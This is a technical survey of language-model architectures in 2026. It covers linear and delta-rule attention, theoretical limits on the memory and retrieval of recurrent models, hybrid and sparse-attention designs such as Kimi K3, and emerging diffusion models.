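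Developers combine the two forms. They split the text into chunks of, say, 64 tokens, compute the scores within each chunk and pass only the matrix S from one chunk to the next. A text of 4,096 tokens then takes 64 sequential steps instead of 4,096, and the model compares each token with at most 64 others.

The delta rule seems to block this shortcut because each correction depends on the memory just before it. The training program of Schlag and colleagues therefore worked through the text one token at a time. Yang, Wang and colleagues removed the obstacle by writing the memory as a sum of stored corrections, S = Σᵢ uᵢ kᵢᵀ. In the first chunk, where the memory starts empty, each correction is

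uₜ = βₜ (vₜ − Σᵢ uᵢ (kᵢ · kₜ))

where the sum runs over the tokens before t. The matrix S has dropped out, and the equation contains only the corrections and dot products of keys. The equations for a whole chunk form a triangular system, which a GPU can solve mostly with matrix multiplications. Later chunks work the same way, except that v is reduced first by what the memory from earlier chunks returns for the key. With this method, Yang, Wang and colleagues trained a DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. On long sequences, all the linear-time models they tested trained faster than a Transformer.

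A fixed-size memory makes it less convenient to reuse earlier work. Many requests to a chatbot begin with the same text, and with full attention the program can cut the key-value cache back to the point where two requests diverge. The program can't rewind a recurrent memory this way, so it has to save copies. Chen and colleagues report that vLLM, a program for running language models, saves one every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt. Storage still grows with the text, though much more slowly than with an ordinary cache.

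### Early claims for pure recurrent models

In 2020 Katharopoulos and colleagues reported that linear attention performed about as well as a Transformer and was up to 4,000 times faster at generating very long sequences. Their practical tests were on images and speech recognition, not language modelling. A year later, Schlag and colleagues found that plain linear attention performed much worse than a Transformer on Wikipedia text.

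Gates and the delta rule closed most of that gap, at least for small models. Yang, Wang and colleagues compared several designs in 2024 at 1.3 billion parameters, with 100 billion tokens of training text for each:

| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average of six language tests | Extracting facts from web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16.85 | 50.9 | 66.6 |
| Mamba | 17.06 | 50.0 | 41.4 |
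| DeltaNet | 16.87 | 51.6 | 49.5 |
| DeltaNet with two full-attention layers | 16.55 | 51.8 | 71.0 |

The recurrent models are about level with the Transformer on the first two measures but far behind on the third, which requires the model to look up details in its input text.

Larger pure models did less well. On another set of benchmarks, a DeltaNet with 3 billion parameters averaged 59.8, compared with 62.3 for a Transformer trained with the same settings. RWKV-6 scored 54.9 at the same size and Mamba 53.3 at 2.7 billion parameters, although these two were trained on different amounts of text. DeltaNet had led the Transformer slightly at 1.3 billion parameters but trailed it by 2.5 points at 3 billion. The benchmarks and training methods differ between the two sizes, so this is not a scaling curve, but a successor to the Transformer would need to improve relative to it as models grow.

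Lahoti and colleagues report that Mamba-3, at 1.5 billion parameters, beats a Transformer by an average of 2.2 points across standard benchmarks and Gated DeltaNet by 1.8. Siems and colleagues also found that their recurrent models outperformed Transformers at 1.3 billion parameters. Both teams tested their own designs. Siems and colleagues call their models' scaling behaviour promising, but these models are far smaller than the largest current ones, so it is unclear whether the lead would last with far more compute.

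Developers of large models have adopted the layers alongside full attention. Lahoti and colleagues cite hybrids from NVIDIA, Tencent and Moonshot that match pure Transformers while running more efficiently. In the last row of the table, replacing just two of DeltaNet's layers with full attention was enough to overtake the Transformer at extracting facts, which suggests why mixing works. Moonshot tested different proportions in its Kimi Linear models and settled on three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for each layer of full attention.

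## What can fixed-size memory not do?

DeltaNet and Mamba predicted text almost as well as the Transformer but were much worse at extracting facts from web pages. This is probably partly because a fixed-size memory can hold only a limited amount of information.

### Counting the states of a memory

A memory of m bits has at most 2^m states. Once a recurrent network has read a text, its output depends only on the state of its memory. Two texts that leave the memory in the same state lead to the same output, so the network can't repeat both correctly. For example, a network with 3 bits of memory has at most 8 states, but there are 16 possible four-bit texts, so it fails to repeat at least half of them.

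Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved in *Repeat After Me* that a network with m bits of memory has a probability of at most 2^m / D^L of correctly copying L tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of D tokens. Extra parameters or extra computation per token don't change this bound.

One head of Kimi Delta Attention has a memory matrix of 128 × 128 numbers, or 262,144 bits at 16 bits per number. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries 15.6 bits, so the matrix can hold at most about 16,800 such tokens. Beyond that length, each additional token divides the best possible chance of recalling the whole sequence correctly by 50,000.

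A model has many such matrices. Kimi K3 has 96 in each of 69 layers, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. By the same count, they could hold about 111 million random tokens, roughly a hundred times the longest text the model accepts in training. So the counting argument alone is no obstacle for a model of this size.

Interference between overlapping keys sets a tighter limit, and it is unavoidable here after 128 tokens. A network can often still recover the right token from a slightly blurred value, so the usable capacity of one matrix is probably more than 128 tokens, but far below 16,800.

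Real text is easier to store than random tokens because much of it is predictable. A loss of 2.0 nats per token corresponds to 2.9 bits, so a perfect compressor could fit about 90,000 tokens of such text into the same matrix. Most tasks also don't require a verbatim copy.

### Copying and looking things up

A Transformer can copy a text by matching short strings. It takes the last few tokens it has written, finds the same tokens in the original and writes the token that comes next. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a Transformer with two blocks that does this. The method can fail only if a matched string occurs twice in the original, and in 300 random letters the chance that any five-letter string repeats is below 1%. A Transformer they trained on the task apparently learned a similar method, since its accuracy held up when strings of up to four letters occurred twice and began to drop when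 five-letter strings did.

In a copying experiment, transformers with about 160 million parameters needed about 100 times fewer examples than a Mamba model of the same size to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. An LSTM with 40 million parameters never learned to copy strings of that length. Lack of space can't explain this, since 300 random letters carry only about 1,400 bits, which about 44 numbers of 32 bits each could hold.

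When the training strings had at most 50 letters, the scores of Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero on strings only slightly longer than that. The Transformers' scores declined more gradually, but rotary position encoding did much worse than no position encoding.

The order of text and question also matters. In another test, models read a string, then a few letters from it, and had to continue the string from that point. After training on strings of up to 30 tokens, Transformers still did well at 100 tokens, while the recurrent models did poorly. When the letters came before the string, the recurrent models succeeded at every length tested, because they only had to remember a few letters until they found a match.

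The same weakness appears in models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of Transformers trained on the same text collection, at sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters. Mamba had slightly lower perplexity. But the smallest Transformer, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba at finding a number in a phone book with 70 or more entries. The two answered questions about short paragraphs equally well, but Mamba fell behind as the paragraphs grew longer.

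Another test supports the point about predictable text. Shuffling the words of natural passages, which makes them harder to compress, hurt both kinds of model but hurt Mamba more. On the shuffled text, the largest Mamba failed to copy any string of 300 tokens.

### Written steps do not restore lost details

Language models often do better on hard problems if they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. In *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) proved that this helps recurrent networks with some problems but does not make up for their small memory in retrieval.

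The proof uses two people, Anna and Ben, who have the same model. Anna runs it on a text of 1,000 random bits and sends Ben only its 500-bit memory. Ben can ask the model for the first bit, then start again from the same memory and ask for the second, and so on. If the model always answered correctly, Ben would recover 1,000 random bits from a 500-bit message, which is impossible. No number of intermediate steps would help, because they take place on Ben's side, after the details have been lost.

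Retrieval can also be part of a problem that doesn't look like retrieval. Wen and colleagues consider a model that reads a list of connections between points and must decide whether they form a tree, a network in which exactly one path joins any two points. Suppose each point connects to one of two hubs, and the last connection in the list joins two neighbouring points. The network is a tree only if those two points belong to different hubs. A model that reads the list once must therefore remember nearly every point's hub, because any such pair might come last. A Transformer can solve the problem by writing out a walk through the network and looking up each connection as it goes.

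A small amount of attention can remove this limit. Wen and colleagues proved that a simple recurrent network with one Transformer layer at the end can perform any polynomial-time computation if it writes out intermediate steps. The recurrent part computes each small step, and attention retrieves the details it needs. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training will find them, and the added layer needs a cache that grows with the text.

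Their experiments agree with the theory at small scale. On the tree problem, Mamba with written steps got worse as the networks grew from 16 to 64 points, while Mamba with one added Transformer layer did about as well as a Transformer. They also tested models of about 1.3 billion parameters on 350 questions that every model could answer from two relevant paragraphs. Adding up to six irrelevant paragraphs in random order lowered Mamba's performance most, and a hybrid with four attention layers did much better. All the models stayed stable when the relevant paragraphs came last, so the length of the text did not cause the drop.

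### Chains of lookups in hybrid models

A hybrid still has less full attention than a Transformer of the same depth, and this matters when the model has to answer without written steps. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He et al., 2026) proves a limit for problems that require a chain of lookups. Suppose a text first lists the building of each department, then the department of each employee, and ends with the name "Ana". To find Ana's building, the model must look up her department and then that department's building. A recurrent layer reads the list of buildings before the text shows which department will matter, so it has to store the whole list. Full attention can fetch Ana's department in one layer and the building in the next.

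In the formal version there are L tables, z₁ to z_L, a starting value z₀ and a query w with several parts:

i₁ = z₁(z₀)

iₗ₊₁ = zₗ₊₁(wₗ, iₗ)

The text gives the tables in reverse order, then the starting value and finally w. The answer is the last value, i_L. Because w comes last, no layer can compute the result of a later step of the chain in advance.

A small Transformer with L + 1 layers of full attention can solve this task. A hybrid with L − 1 such layers can't, even if 2^(3L²) linear-attention layers follow each of them. For L = 2, three layers of full attention are enough, but one followed by 4,096 linear-attention layers is not.

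Extra linear layers help so little because each one passes only a fixed-size summary from one table to the next. If the tables are long enough, many different tables produce the same summaries, even with thousands of layers. Some of these tables require different answers, but the last token receives the same information for each of them.

The theorem applies only to texts of at least (H × d × p)^(2^(4L+2)) tokens, where H is the number of heads, d the length of a head's vectors and p the number of bits per number. For L = 2 the exponent is 1,024, so even if H × d × p were only 2, the text would need more than 10³⁰⁸ tokens. Ye and colleagues describe the task as theoretical and say that its practical implications need testing. The proof gives a reason to expect that hybrids handle shorter chains of lookups in a single pass, but we can't use it to predict how long a text must be before the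 difference shows.

### What sparse attention can miss

Ye and colleagues also compared full attention with a form of sparse attention on a task called 2-Sum. At each position in a sequence of numbers, the model must output whether the current number and an earlier one add up to a multiple of M. With M = 10 and the sequence 3, 8, 4, 7, the answer at the last position is yes, because 3 + 7 = 10. Full attention needs only one layer and one head, with vectors of three numbers.

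The sparse version divides the text into blocks of B tokens, compresses each block into a summary, and uses the summaries to choose a few blocks to read in full. If a summary omits the 3, the layer has no basis for choosing that block. Each summary must therefore describe all the numbers in its block, so its size must grow in proportion to B.

This proof covers a single layer, and real models have dozens. It also barely constrains DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which scores every earlier token separately. This amounts to using blocks of one token, and at that block size the bound is no higher than what full attention needs.

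### Why exact attention is slow

Full attention avoids these losses by comparing every pair of tokens, and the proof by Duman Keles and colleagues, mentioned earlier, suggests that no algorithm can avoid most of that work. The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that, in the worst case, no algorithm can find the true-or-false values that make a logical formula true much faster than by trying every combination.

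The conjecture also implies that any algorithm for finding two perpendicular vectors in two lists of n vectors whose entries are 0 or 1 must take nearly n² steps, at least if the vectors are long enough compared with ln n.

An attention layer can solve this problem if one list supplies the keys, the other supplies the queries, and each score is −2 ln n × (k · q). Every key has the value 1, except for one extra key with a score of 0 and a value of 0. A perpendicular pair has a score of 0, so a query with a perpendicular partner has an output of at least ½. For any other query, each of the n original keys contributes at most 1/n² before normalisation, so the output is at most 1/n. A program that computed attention much faster than n² for every input would therefore find perpendicular pairs faster than the conjecture allows. Even a rough approximation of attention would be enough, because it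 only has to distinguish ½ from 1/n.

Linear attention is faster because it computes a different function. The result also concerns the worst case, and a trained model's scores may be easier to approximate.

### Keeping track of changes

Some problems need little memory but many sequential steps. Suppose five people each hold a different coin, and a text describes a long series of swaps. Any of the 120 possible arrangements can be stored in 7 bits, and a classical one-layer recurrent network can update the arrangement after every swap. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long the text is. It can merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, as in a parallel scan, but longer series need more rounds of merging, about twenty for a million swaps.

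Theorists describe this limit in terms of circuits. A Transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, as is widely conjectured, this class excludes tracking rearrangements of five objects. Tracking chess moves or variables in a program can pose the same difficulty, depending on the notation.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that S4 and Mamba are subject to the same limit, even though they carry a state from token to token. S4 applies the same matrix at every step, Mamba multiplies each number in its state by a separate factor, and circuits of fixed depth can compute long products of both kinds. In their experiments, a one-layer classical recurrent network tracked rearrangements of five objects at every length tested. S4, Mamba and Transformers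 needed more layers as the sequences grew, although S4 and Mamba never needed more than the Transformer.

*The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) proves an exact limit, without relying on a conjecture, for designs like Mamba that multiply each number in the state separately. Assuming numbers of finite precision, one layer can track a group of reversible changes only if their order doesn't matter, as with adding hours on a clock. Order does matter for swaps. If x, y and z are 0, 1 and 2, swapping x with y and then y with z gives 1, 2, 0, while the reverse order gives 2, 0, 1. Two layers can track swaps of three objects, but no number of layers can track swaps of five. The theorem allows factors that rotate pairs of numbers, so it seems to cover Mamba-3.

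The delta rule can escape this limit because it mixes the numbers in the state. Standard DeltaNet can't even determine whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. But according to the comparison by Siems and colleagues, four layers of Gated DeltaNet with write strengths of up to 2 are enough to track rearrangements of any fixed number of objects. Their own version of Kimi Delta Attention needs three layers.

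Transformers can get around their limit by writing down intermediate states as needed. If the model writes down the new arrangement after each swap, each line depends only on the previous line and one more swap. A fixed number of layers can do that, but the model must generate 100 lines for 100 swaps. In theory, a Transformer of fixed size that writes its steps can carry out any computation that takes polynomial time. Chen, Peng and Wu proved in 2025 that a single small layer with written steps can also solve the chain of lookups that deeper networks can't solve in one pass. In practice, recurrent networks can't get around their limit the same way, because they can't write down a detail they have already lost.

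### From worst cases to trained models

The theory predicts retrieval failures fairly well, at least in direction. It would explain why two full-attention layers were enough to remove DeltaNet's deficit at extracting facts. Wen and colleagues also cite tests by Waleffe and colleagues in which 7-billion-parameter Mamba and Mamba-2 models were much worse than a comparable Transformer at looking up numbers in a phone book of only 1,000 tokens.

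The size of the failure is harder to predict, since models often fail long before their memory is full. How a model updates its memory seems to matter as much as how many bits the memory holds. According to codepointer, Mamba-2 scored zero at 1,024 tokens in Moonshot's tests on three artificial tasks, including recalling the value stored under one of many keys. Kimi Delta Attention, which uses the delta rule, matched or beat Gated DeltaNet at every length up to 2,048 tokens.

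Proofs about state tracking have so far been a weaker guide to language modelling. Shakerinava and colleagues found that multi-layer networks often failed to learn rearrangements that they could in theory track. Siems and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model could track more, but this did not help it predict text. Ordinary text may contain few long chains of changes, or models of that size may be too small to benefit from following them.

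## Are the strongest models of 2026 still Transformers?

Fixed-size memories lose details, and full attention takes a lot of computation on long texts. Several developers have therefore built models that use both, with a recurrent memory in most layers and attention in the rest. By the summer of 2026, some of the strongest open-weight models used this design. The strongest models overall are closed, and it is much harder to find out how they work.

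### Kimi Linear

Moonshot AI tried the mixture on a mid-sized model before using it in its flagship. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) combined Kimi Delta Attention with full attention in a 48-billion-parameter network that activates about 3 billion parameters for each token. Seven of its 27 layers use full attention (every fourth layer and the last one), according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The other 20 use Kimi Delta Attention, matching the ratio of about three to one that Moonshot had settled on. The model was trained on 5.7 trillion tokens, according to BestHub's *Inside Kimi Linear*.

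In its main comparison, *Kimi Linear* tests a model with full attention in every layer, a hybrid whose linear layers use Gated DeltaNet, and the same hybrid with Kimi Delta Attention. They scored 47.2, 47.9 and 51.0 respectively on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. Most of the Kimi Delta Attention hybrid's lead over full attention therefore came from its finer gates. Replacing most of the full attention with Gated DeltaNet gained only 0.7 points, which may be noise, but it did no harm on this exam.

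The exam questions fit into 4,000 tokens, so they don't test whether the hybrid can find details in a long text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Linear* page reports a score of 84.3 and a 3.98x speed-up on RULER, a set of artificial retrieval tasks, at 128,000 tokens. At a million tokens, the hybrid takes 1.84 milliseconds to generate each token, compared with 11.48 for a model with full attention, according to *Exact Linear Attention* (2026).

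The 6.2-fold speed-up at a million tokens is larger than the design alone would explain. Even if full attention took up all the time, removing it from 20 of 27 layers would make the model at most 27/7, or 3.9, times as fast, which is about the speed-up at 128,000 tokens. Something else must have contributed at a million tokens, perhaps the way the program handles a very large cache.

Moonshot invented Kimi Delta Attention and so had an interest in the result, but Yandex has since confirmed part of it. In tests for *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised the MMLU-Pro score by about 5 points. Yandex started from the design of Qwen3-Next, which was already a hybrid, so these tests support the choice of linear layer but don't show that a hybrid is better than full attention.

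### Kimi K3

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost sixty times as many as Kimi Linear. *Kimi K3* (2026) states that about 104 billion are active for each token and that the model accepts texts of up to a million tokens. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use full attention with compressed keys and values. As in Kimi Linear, the full-attention layers are every fourth layer and the last.

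The cache for the 24 full-attention layers is 74% smaller than it would be for all 93 layers, but it still grows with the length of the text. The recurrent memories take about 217 MB at two bytes per number, regardless of the text's length.

Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear. Nearly all its changes from a standard design are meant to make it cheaper to use. The exception is attention residuals, which add about 4% to the cost of training and 2% to the cost of running the model but slightly lower the loss. K3 also has no rotary position encoding in any layer. It can do without it because a recurrent layer reads the tokens in order, so the vectors that reach a full-attention layer probably already carry information about position.

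Moonshot claims that K3 improves "scaling efficiency" by a factor of about 2.5 over its predecessor, Kimi K2. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains this as the improvement in the model for a given amount of training compute. The factor doesn't measure the gain from architecture alone, because it covers better training methods and data as well as the linear layers, attention residuals, and a sparser mixture of experts. Qin and colleagues put the gain from attention residuals at 1.35. If that holds for K3, a factor of about 1.9 remains for everything else, and the linear layers account for an unknown part of it.

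According to the company's own announcement (Kimi, 2026), K3 trails Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI in overall performance, and users will notice the gap. This isn't evidence against linear attention, because the three companies also differ in their data, compute and training methods. But K3, the best-documented large hybrid, can't be used to show that hybrids match the best closed models.

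Moonshot seems to have made it practical to reuse earlier computation even though the model's recurrent memory can't be rewound. It wrote code for vLLM that handles this, and it reports that more than 90% of the input in coding work on its own service comes from the cache. It charges $0.30 per million tokens for cached input and $3.00 for new input, so customers have a strong reason to care whether reuse works.

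### K3.1 Pro drops full attention

In November 2026 Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro. According to Raschka, it keeps K3's 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers and replaces the 24 full-attention layers with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, again limited to 2,048 selected tokens per query. At the end of a million-token text, each head in those 24 layers attends to about 0.2% as many tokens as it would in K3.

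K3.1 Pro therefore contains no full attention. The change makes the 24 layers faster, but they keep their full cache and can still access individual tokens. Two models from August 2026, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had already combined linear attention with sparse attention.

Batista, Vatai and Wahib (2026), in *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining*, give a reason for such a step. In a hybrid, the few remaining full-attention layers take up a growing share of the time as the text gets longer, because the other layers do a fixed amount of work for each new token. They restricted these layers in six trained models without changing any weights. Each layer attended only to a window of recent tokens, the first 256 tokens of the text, and a limited number of 32-token pages that seemed most relevant to the current query.

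An automatic search chose each layer's window size and number of selected tokens. For every model, it found at least one setting whose average accuracy on 21 long-text datasets stayed within 0.5 percentage points of the original model's. Qwen3.5-122B then wrote text 1.20 times as fast at 64,000 tokens and 2.23 times as fast at 256,000. On short texts, every setting was slower than the original model.

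These results suggest that hybrids need access to the whole text but rarely need to weigh all of it at once. However, the accuracy tests only went up to 64,000 tokens, and the larger speed-up was measured on longer texts, where accuracy could be worse. The method also doesn't suit every model equally well. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the search left most of the full-attention layers unchanged.

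### The other open-weight models

Tan and colleagues listed the designs of eleven open-weight models with high scores in a ranking by the firm Artificial Analysis, as of 22 September 2026. The table includes all eleven and four others. The designs of AliceAI and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H come from *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026), that of Google's Gemma 4 from *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026), and that of gpt-oss-120b from Batista and colleagues. In the table, "Linear" covers both Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention.

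| Model | Total parameters | Cheaper layers | Full-attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 69 linear | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4 trillion | 3 in 4 linear | 1 in 4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 3 in 4 linear | 1 in 4 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 176 billion | 3 in 4 linear, 1 in 4 sparse | None |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 34 linear, 11 sparse | None |
| AliceAI | 80 billion | 36 linear | 12 |
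| Nemotron-H | Several sizes | Mamba-2 | A few, unevenly spaced |
| GLM-5.3 | 744 billion | Sparse throughout | None |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | Compressed attention throughout | None |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | Sparse and sliding-window | None |
| MiniMax-M3 | 428 billion | 57 sparse | 3 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1.02 trillion | 60 sliding-window | 10 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | Sliding-window | A minority |
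| gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | 18 sliding-window | 18 |
| K2-Horizon | 375 billion | None | All |

Of Tan and colleagues' eleven models, five use linear attention in most layers. Another five use softmax attention throughout but restrict or compress what most layers attend to. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, for example, compresses earlier text more heavily in some layers than in others. Only K2-Horizon compares every token with all earlier tokens in every layer. Outside the eleven, Tan and colleagues name recent Mistral and Llama models among those that keep this kind of attention and only share keys and values between heads.

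So full attention in every layer, the design used in GPT-2 and the 2017 decoder, has become rare among the highest-scoring open models. Attention itself is still common, since none of the eleven models relies on a fixed-size memory alone.

In a larger collection of model releases, Tan and colleagues classified as hybrids none of the 6 from 2022 and 2023, 9 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 of the 27 (63%) from 2026. Their definition of a hybrid includes models that mix sliding-window and full attention, so these counts overstate the spread of recurrence. They also chose the releases by hand, and a company that publishes several versions of one design appears several times. The upward trend is clear enough, but 63% is not an estimate of market share.

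A model's ranking also depends on its size, its data and how long it may reason before it answers, so a high score doesn't prove that its design is better. For example, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B use the same ratio of linear to full attention, but the second has almost ninety times as many parameters.

### MiniMax reversed course

The Chinese company MiniMax adopted linear attention early and then gave it up. MiniMax-01 mixed linear layers with full attention, and *Exact Linear Attention* credits the linear layers with allowing texts of up to 4 million tokens. Its successor M2 returned to full attention in every layer. M3, released in June 2026, uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers and full attention in the other three.

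MiniMax returned to attention that needs less compute, but not to a fixed-size memory. This suggests that the reversal was a decision against recurrence in particular, which would fit the retrieval failures of pure recurrent models. But the reason may have been practical. Software for running full attention is mature, while a recurrent memory complicates caching, and a company might reasonably prefer the simpler system for a product that has to work immediately. M3's sparse layers keep an ordinary cache, so both explanations fit M3 too.

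Like MiniMax's latest models, the latest DeepSeek and LongCat models avoid recurrence. Both families moved from compressed keys and values to sparse attention, and DeepSeek then moved to compressed attention. The Qwen models instead moved from full attention to linear hybrids, and the newest one adds sparse attention. According to Tan and colleagues, these designs don't form a single line of succession.

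### Experiments that vary the share of full attention

Comparing finished models can't show what their linear layers contribute, because the models differ in many other ways. Liu and colleagues trained small models with 376 million, 776 million and 1 billion parameters, varying only the attention at each size. They trained each model on 50 billion tokens in texts of up to 4,000 tokens, then on 5 billion tokens in texts of up to 32,000. The hybrids had three layers of linear or sliding-window attention for each layer of full attention.

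After the first stage, the hybrids had a lower loss than a Transformer with full attention and rotary position encoding in every layer. But Liu and colleagues also tested a control network with full attention in every layer and position encoding in only some, and it too beat the standard Transformer. Part of the hybrids' lead therefore seems to come from having some layers without position encoding, which a developer can arrange in an ordinary Transformer without extra computation.

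The second stage of training, on long texts, changed the ranking of the hybrids. After the first stage, models with sliding windows coped best with texts longer than any they had seen in training. After the second, models with linear attention did better. This favours linear attention, because large models usually go through such a second stage.

Liu and colleagues also varied the proportions, but they divided the heads within each layer between two kinds of attention. They gave one quarter, one half or three quarters of the heads full attention with no position encoding. One quarter worked best in most cases, and larger shares made the models worse at handling texts longer than those in training. If this held for large models, more full attention would not always be better, even with unlimited compute. But their models were at most about a thousandth of K3's size, and they did not vary the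 shares at their largest size.

Several large models use full or sparse attention in about a quarter of their layers: 26% in Kimi Linear and K3, 25% in AliceAI and Qwen3.5-27B, and 24% in GLM-5.3-Flash. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* identifies about one quarter as the most common share of full attention in 2026. Companies read one another's papers, and copying a ratio that works takes less work than testing new ones, so the agreement may reflect copying, though several companies may have found the best value independently. Other ratios have also worked well enough to release. Jamba, an earlier hybrid, has about one full-attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, and gpt-oss-120b uses full attention in half its layers and sliding windows of 128 tokens in the rest.

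Su and colleagues studied the activations inside hybrids. A few numbers in a Transformer's vectors grow several orders of magnitude larger than the rest and stay large through most of the middle layers. In hybrids with little full attention, these numbers rise just before each full-attention layer and fall again afterwards. In models with 1.3 billion parameters and Gated DeltaNet layers, the linear layers between full-attention layers kept 18% of the peak when one layer in twelve used full attention, 27% with one in six and 78% with one in three.

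On this measure, a hybrid with a third of its layers devoted to full attention already behaves much like a Transformer. The large numbers also matter to performance, since deleting only the four largest before each full-attention layer reduced average accuracy by 22% to 64%, depending on the model. The full-attention layers may therefore shape what the linear layers around them do, an effect that counting layers would miss. The measure is narrow, though, and two networks could look alike on it but differ in what they can remember.

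Yandex's published results give some idea of how its hybrid model, AliceAI, handles long texts. In a test that requires finding figures in many financial documents, with up to 128,000 tokens of text, AliceAI and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash both scored 74.1%. In a test of long conversations, AliceAI scored 64.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 68.0%. Only a quarter of AliceAI's layers use full attention, but it evidently did not collapse as pure recurrent models do. The comparison is not controlled, since the models had different training data and DeepSeek's activates about four times as many parameters per token.

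There is less evidence at larger scales. Liu and colleagues cite K3 and OLMo Hybrid, an open model, as signs that hybrids with linear attention also use training compute more efficiently at those scales. But K3's factor of 2.5 includes the effects of other changes, so it doesn't show how much linear attention contributed. The hybrid that Moonshot compared directly with full attention had 48 billion parameters, and its advantage on the exam depended on which linear layer it used.

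### Subquadratic's claims

Subquadratic, a small company in Miami, has claimed to go further than any of these hybrids. Verdict, a business news site, reports that the company presents its model, SubQ, as the end of quadratic attention. SubQ attends only to the relationships that matter and chooses them separately for each input, as DeepSeek Sparse Attention also does. Subquadratic's chief technology officer correctly points out that DeepSeek's selection step is still quadratic, and the company says its own is linear.

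The data firm Appen independently tested the model and reported near-perfect retrieval in texts of 6 million and 12 million tokens, and coding scores close to those of the leading models. These results are good evidence that the company has a working product for very long texts, but they do little to support the claim about linear selection, because a model could retrieve every planted fact even if its indexer scored every token.

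A former OpenAI researcher also called SubQ "almost surely a sparse attention fine tune" of an existing open model, and Subquadratic has conceded that it did not train the model from scratch. This weakens its claim to have created a new class of language model, and another developer's training may account for much of SubQ's coding ability. The attention method could still be useful, since DeepSeek introduced its own sparse attention in much the same way.

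Outsiders have not verified that the selection step is linear, though timing the model would be a fairly direct check. Going from 6 million to 12 million tokens should double the work of a linear step and quadruple that of a quadratic one. The quality of the results also calls for caution, because if the conjectured lower bound on attention's compute holds, a linear selector must sometimes miss tokens that full attention would have used. A planted fact that stands out from its surroundings is probably among the easiest things to select, and a token that matters only in combination with a much later one is harder.

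### GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon

None of these studies examines the design of the newest closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Tan and colleagues ranked only open-weight models, and Moonshot compared K3 with its closed rivals only on performance. The studies therefore don't show whether GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon use full, sparse or linear attention, in what proportions, or whether they use something else. The finding that about half of the leading models are mostly recurrent applies only to open-weight models.

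Open models from two of these companies hint at how their closed models may be built. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 both mix full attention with sliding windows and contain no recurrent layers, so each is a Transformer by most definitions. A company might well use similar designs for its open and closed models so that the same engineers and software can serve both. But it might also keep its best ideas out of the models it gives away, and the savings from linear attention would matter more in a model as large as K3 than in gpt-oss-120b, which is far smaller. Anthropic has no model in any of these comparisons, so there is no similar hint about Claude Opus 5.5.

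The closed models' lead over K3 doesn't show which architecture they use either. Moonshot's rivals could be ahead because full attention works better at that scale, because they have a better hybrid, or because they spent more on compute and data.

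## Which proposals would change more than the attention layer?

The hybrid and sparse-attention models of 2026 changed how information passes between tokens. They still generate one token at a time, put each token through a fixed number of layers, learn mainly by predicting text, and stop learning when training ends. Researchers have proposed alternatives to each of these features, and many of the alternatives still contain a Transformer.

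### Writing many tokens at once

A diffusion language model writes a block of text by making several passes over the whole block. The idea comes from image generators, which turn random pixels into a picture step by step. In training, the network learns to restore tokens that have been replaced with placeholders in real passages. To write, it starts with a block of placeholders. On each pass it predicts a token for every position, keeps the predictions with the highest probability and tries the rest again. For "The museum opens at nine on Sundays", it might settle "museum" and "opens" on the first pass, "nine" and "Sundays" on the second and the small words on the third. A model that writes one word at a time would need seven passes. *LLaDA* is a family of open diffusion models, and *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) gives parallel writing as the reason researchers see diffusion models as potential alternatives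 to ordinary language models.

Diffusion hardly changes the network itself. A token should draw on the words to its right as well as its left, so the mask that hides later tokens has to be removed, at least within the block being written. Attention and the feed-forward layers stay. Google made its diffusion model, DiffusionGemma, by retraining an existing Transformer, a version of Gemma 4 with 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for each token. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) states that the retraining used fewer than 10% as many tokens as the original training. The finished model can still write one token at a time with only a minor loss of quality.

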